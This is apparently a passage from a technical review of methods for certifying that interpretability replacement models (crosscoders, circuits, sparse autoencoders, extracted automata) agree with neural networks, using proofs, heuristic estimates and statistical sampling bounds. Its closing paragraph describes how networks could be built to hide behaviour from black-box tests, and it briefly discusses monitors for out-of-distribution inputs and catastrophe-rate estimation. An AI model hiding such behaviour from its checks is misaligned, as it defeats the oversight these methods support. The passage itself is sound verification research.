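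A bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation. All the networks had the property that the earlier account describes, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made harsher worst-case assumptions than necessary when they turned that account into a proof. A high bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because a proof that is both short and tight has to use real structure in the network.

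### From hand-written proofs to crosscoders

Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that could work on any network for which researchers have trained a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a transcoder and reconstructs a network's hidden vectors at many layers from one shared list of features.

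The procedure applies a layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound, like the one in BlockCert, to the distance between the network's vectors and the crosscoder's reconstruction. To reduce the computation needed for each layer's own error, it treats each feature as if it passed through the layer alone. This is an approximation because a neuron's output depends on the sum of its inputs. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU neuron, the neuron outputs 1, but the larger feature alone would give 3.

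If only the largest feature at a neuron is kept, the error is at most the total size of the other features' contributions. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, the largest feature accounted for 30% of the total on average, leaving 70% as possible error. A training penalty on the smaller contributions raised the largest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Raising it to 80% increased reconstruction loss by about 20%. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

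The procedure gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model. The paper states this limit and presents its measure of feature interaction as the main result. This is the only one of these attempts on a language model, and compounding errors, already a problem for a network with one attention head, are much worse here.

### Heuristic estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the worst case with a typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit that funded their project, has pursued this idea for several years. Its heuristic arguments estimate a quantity from the weights and treat parts of the calculation as unrelated unless something shows that they are related. For the 10,000 errors above, such an argument would estimate the total as near 0, give or take about 1.

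ARC makes its estimates by passing a probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. For example, if the number entering a ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the unit's average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, so there is no need to run the network to find it. The method repeats such steps layer by layer and tracks the most important ways the distributions differ from normal ones.

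ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) aims for an estimate at least as accurate as one from random sampling, in the same computing time. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that makes this possible. The estimate must be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the structure of the network rather than from the assumption that sampled inputs are typical, but ARC has no formal definition of this term. The explanations may be as hard for a person to follow as the network itself, so they would not serve as replacement models in the usual sense.

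ARC reported its strongest result in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026). The task was to estimate an MLP's average output over random inputs. For MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best algorithms sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed to reach the same error. They often took longer to run than sampling, however, because ARC hadn't optimised them for the hardware.

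However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. The method relies on that randomness and does not track the patterns that training creates. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks, including one with 432 parameters. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, with a prize pool of at least $100,000, but that too concerns random networks.

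Without a proof, an estimate is not guaranteed to err in a safe direction. In an example from ARC, a network always outputs 1, but the explanation supplied with it suggests only that the average output is 0. An estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. In ARC's view, it should still adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects them to the others. With 20-bit inputs, it would estimate an average of about 0.0001, when the true average is 1. ARC expects that a short explanation of the constant output exists and would correct the estimate, but someone has to find it.

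A compact proof built on the same poor explanation would give a low but true bound. The heuristic estimate is wrong, and readers can't tell that from the number alone. The accuracy figures for random MLPs are also averages over many sets of weights, so they don't guarantee the result for any one network. That matters for ARC's long-term plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is low enough.

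### Accuracy bounds and equivalence

A proof of accuracy can sometimes be converted into a proof about a replacement model. The program "return the largest number" is always right, so a network's accuracy at finding the largest number in a list equals its top-1 agreement with the program. The cubic proof therefore shows that, on average, the networks agree with this program on at least 95.3% of all lists. But like any comparison of outputs, the bound can't show which of the many correct programs the network resembles internally.

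The length of the proof is the only evidence about that, and it is indirect. As the averaging trick shows, the length depends on the proof writer's skill as well as on the explanation. The bound also allows the network to give any answer on up to 4.7% of the lists, or nearly 800,000.

An accuracy bound guarantees less agreement between a network and its replacement model if the replacement also makes mistakes. If each model is right on a share $b$ of inputs, both are right, and so agree, on at least $2b - 1$ of them. That is 90.6% for $b = 0.953$ but only 40.4% for $b = 0.702$. Most of what a language model writes has no single right answer to score it against.

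A researcher could apply the method directly to equivalence. Gross and colleagues allow any score, so an answer could count as right when it matches the replacement model's top choice. The computation $C$ would then give a lower bound on top-1 agreement. The proof by Wu and colleagues already comes close to this, because their idealised network is a replacement model and step 3 bounds its distance from the real network for every possible input, though there are few enough inputs to enumerate.

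## Probabilistic checks from sampled inputs

A proof about a network has to account for its weights, so it gets harder as the network grows. A statistical bound only requires running both models on sampled inputs. Its strength depends on the number of inputs, not the size of the models, so it can be used for commercial language models as well as toy ones. However, it only bounds how often the models disagree on inputs from a stated distribution, so it can't show that they agree on every input.

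### What a clean sample proves

Let $p$ be the disagreement rate, the probability that a network and its replacement disagree on an input drawn at random from a distribution $D$. Disagreement can mean anything a computer can check on one input, such as a different top token or a score difference above $\varepsilon$. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ inputs independently and finds no disagreement. The chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

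$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 10,000 clean samples the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 disagreements over a billion uses. Lowering it to one disagreement per billion uses would take three billion clean samples. The bound, $3/n$, is a value for $\delta$ in the epsilon-delta definition that Carlini and colleagues use.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the bound on the rate. For 99.9% confidence the 3 becomes 6.9, but halving the bound always takes twice as many samples. The confidence level describes the test rather than the particular model. At 95% confidence, if the true rate is above the bound, at most 5% of repeated tests will produce a clean sample. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this replacement's true rate is within the bound.

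### When the models sometimes disagree

If $k$ of the $n$ inputs show a disagreement, the 95% bound is the $p$ at which a count of $k$ or lower would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

When $k$ is small and $n$ is large, the solution is close to a constant divided by $n$:

| Disagreements found | Bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ |
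| 2 | $6.3/n$ |
| 5 | $10.5/n$ |
| 10 | $17.0/n$ |

Somani's 17-edge quotation circuit failed on one of 512 new prompts. If those prompts were independent draws, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is at most about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. The 340-edge bracket circuit had no failures, so its upper bound is about 0.6%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula. Let $\alpha$ be the accepted chance of error, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Then, with confidence $1-\alpha$,

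$$p \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much too loose bound on the disagreement rate when disagreements are rare. If 10,000 samples show no disagreements, its upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.2%, about 40 times the exact binomial bound of 0.03%. When the models disagree on half the samples, the two bounds are nearly the same, at 51.2% and 50.8%.

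Hoeffding's inequality also works for errors that are numbers. If the error $d(x)$ always lies between 0 and $B$, then with the same confidence

$$\mathbb{E}[d(x)] \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The limit $B$ is essential because without it, a very rare input could add any amount to the true average and still not appear in the sample. KL divergence has no upper limit, but one way to bound it is to mix a small uniform probability into every prediction.

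A bound on the average still permits a large error on a few inputs. If $M$ is the largest error in a sample of $n$ independent inputs, then with 95% confidence at most about $3/n$ of all inputs have an error above $M$. This holds without the limit $B$. BlockCert's certificates record the largest error over a set of prompts, and the set for TinyLlama had ten. If those ten were sampled independently, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of prompts have a larger error.

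### Independence, distribution and tuning

All these formulas assume independent inputs. Tokens from one document are not independent, because a document about an unusual subject may cause errors throughout. If errors affect either all of a document's tokens or none of them, 10,000 tokens from 100 documents count as about 100 draws, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. The safe choice is to count each document as one draw, and as a disagreement if the models differ anywhere in it.

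The formulas also assume that the test inputs come from the distribution the claim is about. If each input is at most $c$ times as common in use as in testing, the disagreement rate in use can be up to $c$ times as high. With $c = 100$, a bound of 0.03% becomes 3%. An adversary can search for an input that causes disagreement and make it arbitrarily more common, so no value of $c$ covers this case.

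The replacement must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test inputs. A researcher who tries 20 transcoders on one test set and keeps whichever passes gives bad ones 20 chances to pass by luck. Dividing $\alpha$ by 20 restores the guarantee and only raises the clean-sample bound from $3/n$ to $6/n$. Training on the test inputs is much worse, and dividing $\alpha$ by 20 doesn't correct for it, because a transcoder could then match the network on those inputs and nowhere else.

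### Extracting automata with queries

Repeated testing is unavoidable when each failed test is used to build the next version of a replacement model. Researchers faced this problem when extracting finite automata from recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a hidden vector. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it moves between a fixed list of states and then accepts or rejects the string. A small automaton is easy to read, so it can serve as a replacement model.

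*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an unknown automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the automaton accepts a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and returns a counterexample if it isn't. If every query is answered correctly, L\* always finds the smallest correct automaton.

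Running the network settles a membership query, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many strings. For some classes of recurrent network the equivalence problem is provably undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Weiss and colleagues therefore approximate it:

1. Group the network's hidden vectors into a few clusters, starting with one, and treat each cluster as a state. This gives a rough automaton for the network.
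2. Explore the rough automaton and the one that L\* proposed side by side until they conflict.
3. Run the network on the strings involved. If the proposed automaton is wrong about one, return it as a counterexample. Otherwise the clusters are too coarse, so split one and start again.
4. Accept the proposed automaton when no conflict remains.

Every counterexample is real because it has been checked against the network. But acceptance is not a proof, because both automata can be wrong in the same way. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the automata doesn't guarantee equivalence with the network.

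They compared this search with random sampling on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses among other letters. Both networks were perfect on about 44,600 training strings. Each extraction had 400 seconds:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with network on training strings | Deepest nesting learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden vectors | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
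| LSTM | Hidden vectors | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Random strings almost never contain deeply nested, balanced parentheses, so the sampler rarely found strings that could be used to correct the automaton. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU network, a common type of recurrent network, wrongly accepted.

Another network recognised simple email addresses with no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. In under two seconds, the guided search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. If the 2,000 test strings were independent draws, they support an error rate of at most 0.15% on strings of that kind, which may well be true. The counterexample is compatible with this bound because few test strings look like "25.net".

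### Equivalence queries as statistical tests

Angluin also proposed a variant of L\* in which random tests replace the equivalence queries, as *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains. The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with a stated confidence, the disagreement rate is below a stated limit. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses the same kind of query to verify programs. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) proposes a probabilistic algorithm of this kind for networks that classify sequences.

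da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the sample size for the $i$-th equivalence query. In the notation used here, it is

$$n_i = \frac{1}{p}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + i \ln 2\right).$$

Without the term $i \ln 2$, this is the clean-sample bound. The extra term accounts for repeated testing by limiting the chance of error to $\alpha/2$ on the first query, $\alpha/4$ on the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds $\alpha$ however many queries the learner makes. With $p$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.005, the first query takes about 1,200 samples and the tenth about 2,450. Anyone who keeps retraining a transcoder until it passes could use the same schedule, with fresh inputs for each test.

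*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a related method that learns an automaton for the strings on which the network violates a chosen property, instead of learning the whole network. If the automaton accepts no strings, the probability of a violation has a proven upper bound. If it accepts any, the network certainly violates the property.

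da Silva and Yovine applied statistical queries to a transformer, a small classifier trained to recognise balanced brackets. Their learner extracts a grammar for nested strings. An earlier version of the method assumes that the network rejects every unbalanced string, so it never runs the network on one. With that assumption, the learner needed 136 queries and recovered exactly the two-rule grammar for balanced brackets.

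The assumption was false. When da Silva and Yovine ran the network on the 78 unbalanced strings that had come up during learning, it accepted 33. They then let the learner use the network's answers on unbalanced strings. The learner tried 12,001 of them, and the network accepted 9,535. These shares don't estimate how often the network accepts unbalanced strings in general, because the learner's search determined which strings it tried. But a single accepted unbalanced string is enough to show that the two-rule grammar doesn't describe the network.

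The statistical guarantee was valid only for the network with all unbalanced strings declared rejected. A certificate for a replacement model could fail in the same way if the test harness drops or relabels some inputs before the comparison. Zhuo and colleagues did a mild version of this when they excluded first tokens from their measurement of reconstruction error.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

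Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote statistical tests for circuits. Their equivalence test compares the circuit's score on a task with the full model's. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the circuit's score on input $x$ minus the model's. The hypothesis under test is

$$\left|\Pr\big(\Delta(x) > 0\big) - \tfrac12\right| < \varepsilon,$$

which means that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to beat each other. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. An independence test asks whether the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, still has any information about how the full model performs. A minimality test asks whether the circuit contains connections that matter no more than a randomly added one.

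They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were compiled from programs, so their true structure was known, and researchers had found the others in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier pattern) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable) | fail | fail | pass |
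| Indirect object ("Mary" in the shop sentence) | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

The failed equivalence tests are evidence that the four discovered circuits don't match their models. The passes are weaker evidence of a match. The test assumes the circuit is equivalent unless the data contradict this, so a circuit can pass because the sample was too small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. A certificate should instead, like the clean-sample bound, start from the assumption that the models disagree more often than the tolerance allows, and accept the replacement only if the data rule that out.

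The relation is also odd for a replacement model. A circuit that is always slightly worse than the model would fail, even though one that is far better on half of the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass. Even an exact copy would fail unless the test treats ties separately, because it never beats the model.

Shi and colleagues also compared circuits with random ones of various sizes. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. However, removing about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on the match. These comparisons show that a circuit is not arbitrary, but they do not bound how far it departs from the model.

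### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) apply Hoeffding's inequality to language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They replace the network's vector at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it and run the rest of the network as usual. They call this altered network the proxy.

Their certificate is an upper bound on the original network's expected loss, in bits per token, on text from the test distribution. It combines three quantities measured on held-out text:

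- the loss of the proxy when it may use only features that were active on an earlier calibration text;
- the average absolute difference between the network's loss and the unrestricted proxy's loss;
- the share of test inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration text.

Call these $\hat R$, $\hat g$ and $\hat\eta$, and let $B$ be the width of the range in which the loss can lie. The network's loss on any input is at most the proxy's loss plus the difference between them. The restricted and unrestricted proxies differ only when a needed feature is missing, and then by at most $B$. With $N$ test sequences and confidence $1-\alpha$, the bound is therefore

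$$\hat R + \hat g + B\hat\eta + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\alpha)}{2N}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

The square roots are Hoeffding corrections for the three measurements, which split the allowed error $\alpha$. To keep the loss bounded, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average each predicted probability with the uniform probability over the vocabulary. This makes $B$ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

For the autoencoder at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the proxy's loss was 6.21 bits, the difference was 0.92 bits, and 0.29% of inputs needed a missing feature. Together these give 7.17 bits, and the corrections for 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens raise the total to 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits.

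The result depended strongly on the layer. The last column below gives the value that the bound approaches as the test set grows:

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Proxy's loss (bits) | Difference in loss (bits) | Top-1 agreement | Limit of the bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
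| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

At layer 16 and earlier, the certificate would be uninformative no matter how much test data was used. Later layers did better, partly because the autoencoders reconstructed them more accurately and partly because fewer layers remained to amplify the errors. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made little difference. At layer 6, the bound was 8.28 bits, compared with 15.62 for a uniform guess and 7.19 for the network's own measured loss.

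The certificate limits how badly the original network predicts text, but not how often the network and the proxy disagree. At layer 20 it counts as informative although the proxy picks the network's top token only 36% of the time, and at layer 30 a third of the top tokens still differ. Testing the network directly on 10,000 sequences, without an autoencoder, bounds its loss at 5.50 bits, well below the certificate's 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and explain that their bound has a different purpose, to test whether the reconstruction keeps enough information to certify the network. That is a reasonable thing to test, but beating a uniform guess is a very weak criterion for it.

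The difference in loss is the most relevant of the three quantities for a replacement model. For layer 30, Hoeffding's inequality bounds it at about 1.12 bits with 95% confidence. This bound does not establish that the two models agree, because the loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token, and increases and decreases in loss can cancel within each 32-token sequence.

Coverage of rare features depended on the amount of calibration text. With 280,000 tokens, 24.7% of Llama-3-8B's test inputs needed a feature that had not appeared in that text, and the bound was 12.05 bits. With 2.24 million tokens, the share fell to 0.29%, while the proxy's loss hardly changed.

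Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also measured the three quantities again on altered text. The resulting certificate was still informative when they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when all the tokens were random. The certificate from ordinary text would not have revealed either change, because its guarantee covers only the distribution it was measured on. In their earlier paper, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the number of active features rose sharply on random noise, which suggests a way to detect such a change. A monitor based on this number could flag inputs that a certificate doesn't cover, but it would miss unusual inputs that activate the normal number of features.

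### Rare disagreements

Sampling can also strengthen a proof over small regions. Suppose a verifier proves that two models agree throughout a small ball around each of 300 randomly drawn images. With 95% confidence, it would succeed around at least 99% of images from the same source. This covers the failures close to tested inputs that Hadad and colleagues found in circuits chosen by testing. It doesn't cover the remaining images, which could be up to 1% of the total, and lowering that limit takes as many samples as before, with a proof for each.

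Low-probability estimation deals with events too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often a small transformer would output a particular unlikely token on inputs from a known distribution. They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If $D(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of input $x$ under the two distributions, then

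$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the models disagree on } x\}\right].$$

Suppose the models disagree on exactly the prompts that contain a certain word, which are one in a million. A researcher who puts the word into half of the test prompts gives each prompt containing it a weight of 0.000002. About 500 of 1,000 test prompts contain the word, so the estimated disagreement rate is $500 \times 0.000002 / 1{,}000$, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

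The reduction in samples depends on knowing which inputs to favor. A researcher who didn't suspect the word would choose some other $Q$, probably see no disagreement, and estimate a rate of zero. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to search for suitable inputs, which helps when the rare output becomes gradually more likely as the search changes the input. It helps much less when only an exact phrase triggers the difference and similar phrases have no effect.

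Activation extrapolation fits a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare event's probability from its tail. It works without observing the rare event, but its accuracy depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation and that both outperformed ordinary sampling. Neither gives a guaranteed upper bound. They tested one model at a time, though the same methods could in principle estimate how often two models disagree. ARC later pursued the same goal without samples in its work on random MLPs.

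Even with better sampling, a check can miss differences between two networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can construct two networks that differ on certain inputs, none of which an efficient black-box test can find. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a pair, but one could exist if whoever trained the network had a reason to hide something. A replacement model could then match the network on every sampled input and still lack the hidden behaviour. Only a method that uses the weights, or some other knowledge of how the network was made, has a chance of finding the difference.
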